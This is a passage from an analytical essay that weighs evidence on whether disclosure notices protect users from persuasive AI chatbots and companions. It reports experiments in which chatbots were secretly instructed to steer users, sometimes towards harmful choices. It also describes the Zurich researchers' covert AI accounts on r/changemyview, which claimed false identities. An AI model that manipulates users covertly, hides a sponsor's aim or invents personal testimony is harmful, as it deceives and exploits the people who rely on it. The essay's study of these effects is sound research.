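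Salvi and colleagues had predicted in advance that the warning and labels would reduce sponsored choices. Their failure to find a significant reduction is the most quotable evidence that disclosure doesn't work, so it matters how strong it is. The standard errors for the two groups are 2.4 and 2.5 points, which gives a rough 95% interval for the difference:

$$-5.7 \pm 1.96\sqrt{2.4^2 + 2.5^2} \approx -5.7 \pm 6.8$$

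The interval for disclosure's effect runs from −12.5 to +1.1 points, so the data are compatible with a notice that does nothing and with one that steers about one person in eight away from a sponsored book. Persuasion raised sponsored choices by 34.4 points over the neutral chat. The best estimate is that disclosure undid about a sixth of that increase, or more than a third at the favourable end of the interval. The researchers chose their sample size to detect differences of about 10 points, so they could easily miss a smaller benefit.

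Their reported p-value of 0.47 makes the result look closer to zero than it is, because they adjusted it for ten comparisons between conditions. That adjustment is good practice for the study as a whole, but the unadjusted value of 0.10 is more relevant to someone interested only in whether disclosure helps.

The researchers also did not randomly assign participants to the unlabelled and labelled persuasion conditions. They ran the unlabelled condition in January 2026 and the labelled one in February, as part of a second study. Although they recruited both groups in the same way, differences between the groups could have hidden a real effect or exaggerated a small one. The only direct comparison within the February study is between labelled and concealed persuasion.

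Another, more basic problem with treating these choices as a failure of disclosure is that the software assigned sponsorship at random among books that matched the reader's request, so a sponsored book was on average as good a match as any other. Someone who noticed the label but took the book because it sounded good had not made a mistake. A label might do more where the sponsored option is clearly worse or costs more, as with the expensive flights that many models recommended to customers.

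The study shows that an ordinary warning and label do not eliminate the effect of a persuasive model. Even at the favourable end of the interval, nearly two-thirds of that effect remains. This result applies to one short session with an unfamiliar chatbot. The exit survey covered the experience and the chosen book, so the experiment is evidence about reliance and does not show whether the labelled group trusted the chatbot less.

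### Knowing about a payment without using it

To correct for biased advice, a person has to know roughly how biased it is, and a disclosure notice seldom includes that. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), participants estimated the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had better information. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was too high. When participants were told about this incentive, they did not discount the advice enough, and the advisers exaggerated more. Participants earned less with disclosure than without it.

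Suppose an adviser believes a jar holds $16. When his interest is hidden, he suggests $20, and the participant accepts that. When it is disclosed, he suggests $25, and she takes off $3 because of it and answers $22. Her adjustment is sensible, but her answer is further from the truth than before.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, studied two reasons why advisers exaggerate. They may expect people to discount what they say and inflate it to compensate. They may also feel that a warning entitles them to be less scrupulous, which psychologists call moral licensing. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011), in *The Limits of Transparency*, report that participants in one of these studies judged misleading advice less unethical when a disclosure came before it. A smaller group of advisers instead toned down their advice so that it would seem believable.

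The models in the bookshop, by contrast, used almost the same tactics with labels as without, although they sometimes presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality. A model earns no commission, but the people who write its instructions may profit from the sale. A manager who has approved a clear label might feel freer to approve a pushier prompt, and an experiment that holds the prompt constant can't detect that.

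Under better conditions, people can discount biased advice properly. According to Loewenstein and colleagues, participants who received a single piece of biased advice took it largely at face value, with or without disclosure. They gave it less weight when they also had advice from someone with no conflict. This seemed to work only if they received both pieces of advice at once, knew which adviser had the conflict, and could see that the biased advice was biased. Other researchers found that repeated feedback or the power to punish biased advisers might help. A user of an AI companion seldom has any of these advantages. She gets one recommendation in a private chat, and if she tries a sleep remedy it suggests and sleeps better the next week, she can't tell whether the remedy was responsible.

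In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) also criticize the more encouraging experiments, arguing that disclosure works best in laboratories where it is unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. Real bias is usually harder to spot, and a doctor or an AI companion with a sponsor may recommend something that does work.

People can also take a disclosure as a point in the adviser's favour. *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue* (Sah, Malaviya and Thompson, 2018) found that a disclosure on a blog could increase readers' trust in the blogger's expertise and make the post more persuasive. According to *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023), readers aged 18 to 24 saw a student-life blogger's post praising a flat-hunting website, and for some of them it included a bold statement that the website had paid for the review. Those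 readers were more inclined to click the link and follow the blogger's advice, although fewer than half could recall the disclosure. When the researchers asked people to write down their thoughts about the disclosure, this effect shrank, but the post often remained at least as persuasive as it was without one.

Across 61 papers, disclosure lowered credibility on average, so this result is probably an exception that depends on readers paying little attention. Still, it shows why it could matter that the models' output sometimes presents sponsorship as a mark of quality. A user who reads that a well-known sleep clinic "partners with" her companion might take that as a credential.

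### Patients who knew and did not mind

The best field evidence comes from people who had a real adviser and something at stake. Sah and her colleagues ran a preregistered experiment with just over 1,900 patients at two outpatient clinics of Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital group. Before their appointments, some patients received a letter from the hospital disclosing that their doctor had financial ties to industry worth at least $20,000 and explaining the risks and benefits of such ties. Others received the standard appointment letter.

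When surveyed after the appointment, 57% of these patients knew about their doctor's ties. Yet those who had been sent the letter trusted the doctor and the hospital about as much as the others, and did not miss or cancel significantly more appointments. Of the patients who remembered the letter, only 6% said it had affected their opinion of the doctor. The study had enough participants to detect even a small difference in trust, so this null result is more convincing than the one for books.

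This result is a problem for both views discussed so far. If knowledge breeds distrust, trust should have fallen among patients who understood the letter, and it didn't. The view that notices fail because people miss them can't explain the result either. Sah thinks the patients were protecting their confidence in a doctor they could not easily replace. A user who has spent eight months with a companion might have a similar motive. But the researchers found the same result among new patients, who had no relationship to protect, so this explanation may be incomplete.

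The letter also differed from the sleep remedy case because it disclosed a general tie to industry, which patients may have expected of a leading specialist. The woman learned that a manufacturer had paid for the specific advice she had followed. A patient who heard that her doctor earned a fee for prescribing her pill might have reacted differently. In an experiment with recorded consultations, participants who heard a doctor disclose a fee for referring them to a drug trial did trust his advice less.

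### When a notice adds pressure

Disclosure can make people follow advice they have stopped trusting, as Sah, Loewenstein and Cain showed in *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013). They paired strangers and had one person in each pair, the chooser, pick between two lotteries with small prizes such as gift cards and chocolate bars. The other advised the chooser. In a pilot test, 98% of people preferred lottery A. In the conditions with a conflict of interest, the adviser won a prize only if the chooser took lottery B. The choosers could see every prize, so they needed no expertise to tell that A was better.

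When the adviser recommended B without disclosing his interest, 53% of choosers took it. When he had to write that he would gain if they chose B, 81% took it. Choosers who read this disclosure agreed less that the adviser had put their interests first (2.86 against 3.35 on a five-point scale), but they rated him no more or less honest. They also reported feeling more uncomfortable about turning him down and more pressured to help him.

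The researchers then changed who disclosed the conflict and whether the adviser was watching. The table covers only choosers whose adviser recommended the worse lottery.

| Experiment | Situation | Took the worse lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Larger prizes | No disclosure | 36% |
| | Adviser discloses | 82% |
| Source of the notice | Adviser discloses | 84% |
| | Organisers disclose | 52% |
| Who knows about the notice | Adviser discloses | 92% |
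| | Organisers disclose, and the adviser knows | 72% |
| | Organisers disclose, and the adviser does not know | 47% |
| Choice made in private | No disclosure | 15% |
| | Adviser discloses | 59% |
| Choice made in front of the adviser, then reconsidered alone | No disclosure | 28%, then 28% |
| | Adviser discloses | 88%, then 50% |

Trust was about the same whether the adviser or the organisers disclosed the conflict, but people complied more when the adviser did. So the information seems to have lowered trust, and hearing it from the adviser in person seems to have created pressure to comply. Sah and colleagues compare this to meeting a beggar in the street, where refusing becomes slightly unkind once both people know what one of them wants. In *Insinuation Anxiety*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain later described another source of pressure, the worry that turning down the advice will look like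 an accusation of bias.

The effect also appeared outside the prize lotteries. Sah recounts that on a ferry from Long Island to Connecticut, a man paid passengers $5 to answer a short survey and offered to swap the money for a mystery lottery worth less on average. Without a recommendation, 8% took the lottery, compared with 20% when he recommended it. When he also said he would get a bonus if they chose it, 42% took it, even though they trusted him less.

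Choosing in private and hearing about the conflict from someone other than the adviser both reduce the pressure to comply, but these experiments give little evidence that either makes disclosure protect people. Choosers who heard about the conflict from the organisers took the worse lottery about as often (52%) as choosers in the original experiment who heard nothing (53%), though the prizes differed slightly, so the comparison is loose. Among people who chose in private, disclosure by the adviser still raised compliance from 15% to 59%. That result comes from only 48 people, who knew the adviser would eventually learn their choice.

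It is uncertain whether any of this carries over to AI companions. The advisers in these experiments were people who stood to lose a prize, and a user who remembers that software has no prize to lose may feel no obligation. She might feel some if the companion disclosed the payment in character, for instance by saying that a purchase would help keep it running. The line in the settings menu is more like a note from the organisers, because she can read it and decide without having to face or answer anyone. If companions do create social pressure, a notice from outside the conversation should be safer than one in the character's own voice.

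### When people do change course

The end of the bookshop experiment is harder to reconcile with the idea that disclosure changes nothing. After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take $1 instead, and about 35% kept it. The researchers then explained the purpose of the study, told participants which books were sponsored, and let them decide again.

After unlabelled persuasion, the share of people keeping their book fell by 5.2 percentage points. In that group, 26 people switched from the book to the money and five switched the other way, a net loss of 21 of the about 152 people who had first kept the book, or roughly one in seven. After the search page, the share fell by 1.2 points, which was not significant.

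The group that had seen the warning and labels fell almost exactly as much as the others (5.0 points). If the labels had already made the persuasion clear, these people should have had less to learn from the debriefing. They seem to have learned something new from it, perhaps that the chatbot's enthusiasm had nothing to do with the book's merits. Many people evidently recognised an advertisement without understanding how it was influencing them, a distinction that also mattered in the research on sponsored content.

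Salvi and colleagues interpret the drop as reactance, but a calm person would also value the book less after learning that the praise for it was sponsored. Some participants may have guessed that the researchers expected them to reconsider. The researchers also suggest that trust built through conversation may be unusually fragile. The evidence for this is thin because the share also fell by 3.2 points after the neutral chat, and the extra 2-point drop after persuasion could be chance.

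The debriefing resembles the woman's discovery more closely than the labels do, because it came after the choice and identified the exact product. About six in seven keepers, the people in her position in the experiment, still wanted the book, on balance. But they were choosing between a free book and a dollar and had known the chatbot for a few minutes, whereas she has paid for a remedy that affects her health, on the advice of a companion she has confided in for months.

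Research on prices gives further reason to doubt that signalling a motive leaves behaviour unchanged. *Artificial Persuasion* (Farmer and Harding, 2026) studied how profit motives affect AI sales agents. According to Tannenbaum's summary in *ChatGPT Can't Sell* (2026), explicit signals of a profit motive can reduce what people will pay for products recommended by an AI, relative to products recommended by a person. Tannenbaum also cites earlier work by Adelle Yang and two co-authors on the commercial penalty for an AI agent that people see as single-mindedly pursuing profit. Tannenbaum's company has commercial ties to an AI sales agent, though the finding is unfavourable to such products.

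Farmer and Harding compared AI recommendations with human ones, so their result may reflect a dislike of machines that sell as much as a general effect of disclosure. But it concerns what people will pay, which a count of choices can miss, since people may pick the promoted product and still refuse to pay full price for it. The $1 offer in the bookshop was a crude test of the same thing, and the labels made no difference there. At first, 38.7% of the labelled group kept their book, against 37.6% of the unlabelled group, and only the debriefing lowered those figures. These results would be consistent with each other if people need to understand the seller's motive, not just see a label, before they value a product less.

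## The view that openness preserves trust and concealment destroys it

A third view holds that users mind a persuasive goal less than its concealment, so an operator who declares the goal keeps more trust than one whose users discover it. Most adults know that somebody has to pay for a companion. The woman with the sleep remedy might have accepted a sponsored suggestion if a note had disclosed the payment, but she learned of the payment and its concealment at the same time.

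The argument depends on the difference between goodwill and honesty. A payment gives a user a reason to doubt the companion's goodwill whenever she learns of it. Concealment also gives her a reason to doubt its honesty, and that doubt is harder to limit because an operator that kept quiet about this payment may have kept quiet about others.

To test this view, researchers need to measure trust in the same system in three situations: while its goal of persuading users is hidden, after the operator discloses that goal, and after users discover it some other way. If the loss of trust comes from knowing the goal, disclosure and discovery should lower trust about equally, because users end up knowing the same thing. If most of the loss comes from concealment, trust should be much lower after discovery than after disclosure. Most disclosure experiments measure trust only in the first two situations.

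Across the studies of sponsored content, notices that came after the content hurt credibility far more than earlier notices did, as this view predicts. But in the bookshop experiment, people who had seen a warning and labels gave up their books after the debriefing about as often as people who had seen neither.

### Suspicion and credit for candour

A disclosure notice can help a reader recognise an advertisement and read it more critically, but it may also make her think better of the source for telling her. If the two effects are about the same size, they cancel out, and an experiment that measures only her final opinion will show no effect. This could explain some of the null results that critics of disclosure rely on.

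*Disclosure-Driven Recognition of Native Advertising* measured both effects in one experiment. Native advertising imitates the style of the content around it. The researchers had 206 people in the Netherlands, mostly women and on average 23 years old, read an invented blog post about bicycle lights that mentioned the brand AXA twice. Half of them saw a line under the title disclosing that AXA sponsored the post. All the readers then rated, from 1 to 7, whether the post was advertising, how obvious its sponsorship was, how dishonest or biased it seemed, and what they thought of the brand.

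Overall, the notice had no detectable effect on opinions of the brand or on intentions to buy. Only 45% of the readers whose post carried the notice could pick it out afterwards. The two effects appeared when the researchers kept just the 133 people who correctly remembered whether there had been a notice. Multiplying the links in each chain gives the effect on brand attitude in points:

$$\text{suspicion: } 0.56 \times 0.32 \times (-0.53) \approx -0.09$$

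$$\text{candour: } 1.32 \times (-0.23) \times (-0.53) \approx +0.16$$

In the first line, the notice raised recognition of the post as advertising by 0.56 points. Each point of recognition was associated with 0.32 points more criticism of the post, and each point of criticism with a brand rating 0.53 points lower. In the second line, the notice made the sponsorship seem 1.32 points more obvious, and readers who found it more obvious criticised the post less. The two effects did not differ significantly in strength, and there was again no detectable net change in attitude to the brand.

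This is decent evidence that candour can help, but the effects are tiny and the test was lenient (one-tailed, with 90% confidence intervals). The researchers also dropped everyone who misremembered, which lost the benefit of random assignment, since people who notice small print may differ from people who don't. Their measure of candour included items such as whether the blog made the sponsor's name obvious, and a reader can agree that it did without thinking any better of the writer.

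The credit also seems to depend on what the source admits. Pfeuffer (2018), in *The Effects and Underlying Mechanisms of Sponsorship Disclosure in eWOM*, studied online product reviews in which the reviewer disclosed a general sponsorship, a free product, a payment or a sales commission. Disclosing a free product was the only disclosure that didn't reduce trust. More detailed disclosures made people like the reviewer better, but only for goods that buyers have to use before they can judge the quality. A sleep remedy is one of those goods. However, a companion's operator is more likely to receive a payment or a commission than a free product.

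Operators may earn even less credit for a notice that the law requires. Users learn something about a firm when it volunteers the information and loses some sales by doing so, but they can't use a notice that every firm has to post to tell honest firms from dishonest ones.

### When covert marketing comes to light

Marketers have long placed brands in content that doesn't look like advertising. *An Examination of the Effects of Activating Persuasion Knowledge on Consumer Response* (Fischer, Wei and Main, 2008) reports three experiments on brands that use such tactics. Alerting people to the tactic could lower their opinion of the brand. The effect depended on how appropriate they thought the tactic was and how well they knew the brand, and under one condition their opinion improved. *Consumer responses to covert advertising in social media*, an experiment on YouTube, also found that knowing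 about the tactic changed how people responded to unfamiliar brands, and it warns of lasting damage to those brands.

So discovering hidden persuasion does not always destroy trust, which counts against the claim that concealment does. Because reactions depend on how appropriate the persuasion seems, they might be harsher with a companion. People expect products in a film to be there for a reason, and many would not mind learning that a carmaker had paid. Somebody who talks to a companion about her insomnia probably doesn't expect a manufacturer to influence the answer. The effect of familiarity is harder to predict because she knows the companion but not the remedy's maker, so the maker could lose more trust than the companion does.

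Both studies examined how knowledge of a covert tactic affects a brand. They can show how much discovery damages the brand, but not whether disclosing the tactic at the start would have done less damage.

### Owning up to AI, and getting caught

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona have compared admission with exposure for a different secret, the use of AI for a piece of work. They ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people on how others judge someone who has used AI in this way. Ober (2025) reports in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* that students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Gentler wording, such as a statement that a human had reviewed the output, did not prevent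 the drop.

Admitting to AI use lowered trust here. Schilke and Reimann think that people still expect human effort in writing and thinking, so an admission makes the work look less legitimate. But trust fell further when somebody else revealed the AI use, for instance by running the work through a detector. The researchers say in the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025) that trust can fall most steeply when people use AI quietly and others find out later. Neither article gives a figure for the extra loss.

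The order is therefore $T_h > T_d > T_f$, as the openness view predicts. It also means that silence is the best policy for anyone who is never caught. If $p$ is the chance that users find out, an operator who cares only about trust does better by declaring the goal when

$$p > \frac{T_h - T_d}{T_h - T_f}$$

Suppose users' trust is 5.0 while the persuasive goal is hidden, 4.6 if the operator declares it and 3.5 if users discover it. Declaring the goal lowers trust by 0.4 points and discovery lowers it by 1.5, so declaring preserves more trust on average when the chance of discovery is above 27%. Most people whom the bookshop's chatbot covertly steered noticed no bias, so operators may have little reason to be open even if this view is right about users. Schilke and Reimann similarly expect the threat of exposure to make people in workplaces follow a disclosure rule only if the organisation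 enforces it strictly.

These experiments concern the use of AI, however, not a persuasive goal. A student who learns that software graded her essay may feel that her professor put in too little effort, but she hasn't learned that the professor wanted to sell her something. Most companion users already know they are talking to an AI, but they might discover whose interests it serves. The ordering of the results may apply to them, but the percentages can't.

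### The AI accounts on r/changemyview

The best-known case of covert AI persuasion took place in r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million members. People there post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their mind, they award its author a "delta". Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich used AI accounts to post replies in the forum without telling anyone.

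The team's draft report, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes three versions. In the first, the models received only the post they were answering. In the second, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the poster's history. The third used a model trained on replies that had previously earned deltas. After excluding deleted posts, the team had 478 replies. The first two versions earned deltas 17% and 18% of the time and the third 9%, compared with 3% for ordinary members. According to the draft, nobody on the forum suggested during the experiment that AI had written the replies.

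Many of the accounts used invented identities, including a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter and a patient treated badly by a foreign hospital. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed the 1,532 comments that became public and found that 43% claimed a demographic, professional or personal identity and about 65% appealed to first-hand experience.

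The researchers wrote to the forum's moderators on March 17, 2025, after the experiment had ended. They apologised for breaking the ban on AI-generated comments but argued that the study was important enough to justify it and would have been impossible with disclosure. The moderators complained to the university and waited for an answer. Members heard about the experiment nearly six weeks after the moderators did, and from the moderators rather than the researchers who had deceived them. On April 26, the CMV Mod Team (2025), in *META*, published an account of the experiment and listed the AI accounts that were still active so that people could read their comments.

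The moderators called the forum "a decidedly human space" and asked the university to apologize and help stop publication. Members and onlookers left about 1,500 comments. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, called the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen", according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Reddit's chief legal officer said the company was preparing formal legal demands.

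The university's first response was milder. Its ethics commission formally warned the lead researcher and promised stricter review, but judged the risks minimal and the findings too important to suppress. As the anger grew, the researchers apologised to the members and decided not to publish. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the university's ethics committee had given them non-binding advice beforehand to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules.

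This gives the openness view some support, because the persuasion itself was never secret. The forum's rules require every direct reply to a post to challenge some part of it, so members had invited strangers to change their minds. Their complaints were about what the researchers had hidden. But the researchers had lied about rape and race through their accounts, profiled members without consent, and broken the forum's rules. An undisclosed sponsor might provoke much less anger than a false story of abuse.

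Anger is also a poor measure of trust. Even if each of the 1,500 comments had come from a different member, fewer than one in 2,500 members would have commented, and people who don't mind seldom say so. Someone can also post a furious comment and go on using the forum as before. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether members would still trust that they were not arguing with bots. Answering that would take figures, such as how many members stopped posting and whether those who stayed awarded fewer deltas.

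Two readers who commented under the Retraction Watch article reacted differently to the same news. One wrote that if AI replies became common, they would stop letting anything online change their mind. The other thought the trust had been misplaced to begin with, and the experiment had only exposed the mistake. On that view, losing trust would be an improvement, and the same could be true for a companion's users if they had trusted it more than its operator deserved.

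### Declared to some, discovered by others

To test this view fairly, researchers would give two groups the same companion with the same persuasive goal. The operator would declare the goal to one group at the start, and the other group would discover it weeks later. Once both groups knew about the goal, the researchers would measure how honest and well-meaning they believed the companion to be, and whether they still followed its advice. No study with AI appears to have done this.

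*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) comes close to testing whether openness preserves trust, since it compares notices for one persuasive chatbot, but none of its groups finds out later that the chatbot was designed to persuade. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026) comes closer to testing whether concealment destroys trust. For a month, 22 adults chatted with "Day", a real AI companion whose instructions included a hidden aim for each conversation, such as pressing a subject more deeply or moving on to a new one. The researchers then revealed those aims in interviews. Some participants felt empowered by what they learned, while others felt disenchanted. The sample is small and Day had nothing to sell, but the split suggests that discovery may not always destroy trust. The study had no group that knew about the aims from the start, so it can't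 show whether openness would have prevented the disenchantment.

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, come closest to the full comparison. They had 488 Americans seek advice from a chatbot secretly instructed to steer them towards something harmful, such as high-risk decisions for a person who asked about money. For 238 of them, an interface interrupted the chat after the third reply with a warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. It then tagged each manipulative reply and let participants see the tactic and hidden aim behind it. The other 250 chatted without warnings or tags and learned of the chatbot's secret instructions only in the debriefing.

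People who had the interface shifted their beliefs 78% less towards the chatbot's hidden aim. They also trusted its good intentions less, rating them 3.51 out of 7, compared with 5.02 in the other group. After the debriefing, when everyone knew about the aim, those who had learned of it midway through the chat still rated the advice lower than the others did.

That last result is only limited evidence against the openness view, which would predict more bitterness from the people who found out late. Nobody in the experiment had an honest operator. The interface flagged the chatbot's manipulation to one group as it happened, and the researchers revealed it to the other group afterwards, so the experiment compared early exposure with late exposure. The first group also saw the chatbot keep manipulating them, with a tag under each attempt, while the second group got a single explanation at the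 end.

The gap between 3.51 and 5.02 doesn't settle the matter either, because the group with the higher score had not yet learned of the deception. After the debriefing, Smith and colleagues asked again about the advice and about AI assistants in general. They did not ask the late discoverers again whether they trusted this chatbot's intentions, so the study did not measure $T_f$, which the argument depends on.

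## Whether people need to know it is a machine or what it is trying to do

Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required firms to tell people when they are talking to an AI. The woman with the sleep remedy already knew she was talking to one, but she would have had to see the companion's instructions to suspect a payment. Researchers can test how much this extra knowledge matters by giving people the same persuasive chatbot with different notices.

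### One chatbot, three notices

Adrian Rauchfleisch and Andreas Jungherr ran the most direct comparison in July 2026, for *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. They asked 1,500 UK adults to each rate their opinion of one of 60 policies from 0 to 100. Each person then exchanged two to six rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for the policy on behalf of an unnamed campaign. The chatbot had instructions to persuade with facts and evidence, without revealing that it was trying to persuade. Participants then rated their opinion again.

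Some participants saw no notice. Others saw a card with the EU's official "AI generated" badge and a statement that they were about to talk to a chatbot, not a person. For the rest, the researchers added the sentence "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion" to the card, named the policy the chatbot would argue for, disclosed that it had instructions to hide this aim, and quoted its instructions. Everyone who saw a card had to wait ten seconds before continuing, and a one-line version stayed above and below the chat. The researchers did not tell the chatbot which notice a person had seen, so it could not adapt its arguments to the notice.

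Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points among people who saw no notice, 13.1 points among those who saw the AI label, and 6.3 points among those who saw the goal and instructions. The table adjusts the differences for people's initial opinions, which is why its first figure is smaller than the raw half-point gap between the first two groups.

| Outcome | AI label compared with no notice | Goal and instructions compared with AI label |
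|---|---|---|
| Shift towards the policy (0–100) | +0.06 | −6.83 |
| Warmth towards the chatbot (0–100) | +1.35 | −5.02 |
| Belief that the chatbot tried to manipulate them (1–7) | +0.05 | +0.62 |
| Awareness of being persuaded (1–7) | −0.14 | +0.71 |
| Arguing back in their heads (1–7) | +0.15 | +0.49 |
| Anger (1–7) | +0.02 | +0.13 |
| Acceptability of the campaign's methods (1–7) | −0.05 | −0.34 |
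| Support for penalties against the campaign (1–7) | −0.04 | +0.35 |

None of the differences in the middle column is statistically significant. In the right-hand column, all of them are except the one for anger.

People who knew the goal seem to have resisted by arguing. In the chat, 15.5% of them wrote something like "I'm not convinced", compared with 7.1% of those who saw no notice and 7.5% of those who saw the AI label. They also stayed in the conversation slightly longer than people without a notice, and they were hardly angry. This fits Wood and Quinn's review of forewarning and gives little support to reactance, which should involve some irritation. The researchers asked about arguing and anger only after measuring opinions, so the results can't show that the arguing caused the resistance.

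Half of the chatbot's influence remained even though people had read its instructions. This does not necessarily mean the notice failed, because a good argument for a policy is still good when it comes from a campaign. By the end, only 79% of people correctly recalled seeing the notice. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that it reduced the shift by 8.6 points among those who took it in.

The study used 60 policies chosen because opinions on them had moved a good deal in an earlier experiment, and it tested only one model with one set of instructions. The estimated effect was a reduction for every policy, but the statistical method pulls each policy's estimate towards the average, so this consistency is weaker evidence than it seems.

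### Why the AI label changed nothing

A result that isn't statistically significant may mean that there is no effect or that the study was too small to find one. The bookshop experiment left exactly this doubt about "Sponsored" labels. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr addressed it with an equivalence test. Before collecting data, they decided to treat any difference smaller than 3.7 points in either direction as practically equivalent to none. They then tested two hypotheses: that the AI label reduced persuasion by at least 3.7 points, and that it increased persuasion by at least that much. Rejecting both leaves only small effects. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval, from −1.97 to 2.08, lies within the limits:

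$$-3.7 < -1.97 \quad \text{and} \quad 2.08 < 3.7$$

The label passed, and would have passed with limits as narrow as 2.1 points. It also passed similar tests for warmth and perceived manipulation. Applying the same test to the bookshop's labels, using the published standard errors, rules out only effects larger than about 11 percentage points. So there is good evidence that the AI label did almost nothing, whereas the bookshop result shows only that no effect was detected.

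Of the people who saw the AI label, 97.8% remembered it, but they learned very little from it. When the researchers asked participants whom they had been talking to, 98% of those who were shown no notice said an AI chatbot. Nearly 30% of that group also remembered seeing a label, though they had not been shown one.

This can't be the whole explanation, because labels have also made no detectable difference when they told people something they didn't already know. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay their athletes. Only 31% of those who saw no label thought an AI had written it. Opinions moved by 9.7 points on average, and the group told that an "expert AI model" wrote the message differed from the unlabelled group by 0.11 points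 (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). The word "expert" may have offset some distrust, and the data are from 2024.

In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had a model try, in live conversation, to talk 955 people out of a conspiracy theory or another belief that experts reject. They told some participants that their partner was an AI and others that it was an "expert". This also made no significant difference to how far participants' beliefs weakened. In the expert group, 45% later described their partner in terms that clearly meant a human, and 21% suspected an AI.

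In all of these experiments, the persuasion consisted mainly of facts and reasons, which a reader can assess without knowing who put them together. A photograph, however, is evidence only if somebody took it. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025) reports two experiments in which labels on posts with AI-made images lowered belief in the images' implied claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. Identity might matter in the same way if a companion's character claimed that the sleep remedy had worked for her. A user who thought the character was a real woman would have to discard that testimony after learning that it came from a machine.

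Earlier research on labelled text had mixed results. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes one experiment in which people rated an adviser as less competent after learning that it was an AI but were just as willing to use its advice. In another, people judged arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to an AI. Gallegos and colleagues point out, though, that how persuasive people judge an argument to be often differs from whether it changes their minds.

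*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) did find that a chatbot changed people's beliefs less when they knew it was an AI. The researchers recruited people with negative views of the COVID-19 vaccine and had a chatbot dispute a conspiracy theory they held about the disease. Confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points among people who knew they were talking to an AI and by about 13 among those who believed they were talking to a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. People saw the AI as less neutral, which seemed to account for much of the difference. But the researchers removed 87 people who doubted that their partner was human and had no reason to remove similar people from the AI group, so those left in the human group may have been unusually trusting.

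Ballot and colleagues suggest that whether a source is human or AI matters more for health, where people have more at stake, and that people have become warier of AI. If they are right about health, an AI label could affect how a user responds to a companion's advice about sleep, at least if she believes the companion is human, which most users presumably don't.

In 2019, when fewer people had talked to a convincing machine, telling customers they were talking to one could sharply reduce sales. In *Machines versus Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive sales calls from chatbots or human workers. Undisclosed chatbots sold as much as skilled workers did, but disclosure before the conversation cut purchases by more than 79.7%. Luo and colleagues report that customers thought the disclosed chatbot knew less and had less empathy, and that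 the drop in purchases was smaller among people who had used AI before.

The setting, as well as familiarity, may explain part of the contrast with 2026. People who receive a sales call can hang up as soon as they hear that a machine is calling. Participants in the British study had to complete two rounds of chat, and only 15 of the 1,025 who reached a card left before the chat began. The experiment therefore can't show whether a notice would put people off starting a conversation, though a companion's user has already decided to have one.

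### A warning without the details

The British card revealed a goal, a method and an instruction to conceal, so it is hard to tell which of them mattered. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a much simpler warning on 3,208 Americans in two studies. Before the chat, some participants read that large language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side of an issue. The warning did not mention what the model they would chat with had been told to do.

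In one study, GPT-4.1 discussed housing policy using either facts or emotional appeals. In the other, Grok 4.5 discussed one of 15 political topics, such as the minimum wage or the death penalty. The model argued against the participant's view. If her view was near the middle of the scale, the researchers chose the model's side at random. Across both studies, warnings reduced the shift in opinion by 48.1% (95% confidence interval 36.8% to 59.5%).

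This is almost the same proportion as in the British study, but the absolute effect was smaller. Opinions moved less even without a warning, and the warnings reduced the shift by an average of 2.1 points out of 100, compared with 6.8 for the British card. The percentage is also inexact, because some of the movement in the unwarned group probably had nothing to do with the chatbot. People who give an extreme answer often give a milder one when asked again.

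In the Grok study, a third group read the general warning and also learned which side the model was told to take. Their opinions moved 3.5 points less than those of people who got no warning, compared with 3.2 points less for people who read only the general warning. The extra detail had no detectable effect, but the study was small and could have missed a benefit of about three points.

One possible reason is that the model began arguing at once, so participants who knew it might have a motive could see what that motive was. The sleep-remedy companion, by contrast, talked about the woman's sister, her work and her money, and mentioned the remedy only once. A general warning that AI can have motives would not have told her which of these subjects was sponsored. Naming the goal may therefore be more useful in a companion than in a political debate, but no experiment has tested this.

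The American results also bear on the dispute about concealment. The general warning did not accuse the chatbot of hiding anything, but it reduced persuasion by about as large a share as a card that made that accusation. People evidently don't have to feel deceived to resist persuasion, though they may have to feel deceived to lose much trust. Orchinik and Rand did not ask what participants thought of the particular chatbot they had talked to.

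### The chatbot, its sponsor and AI in general

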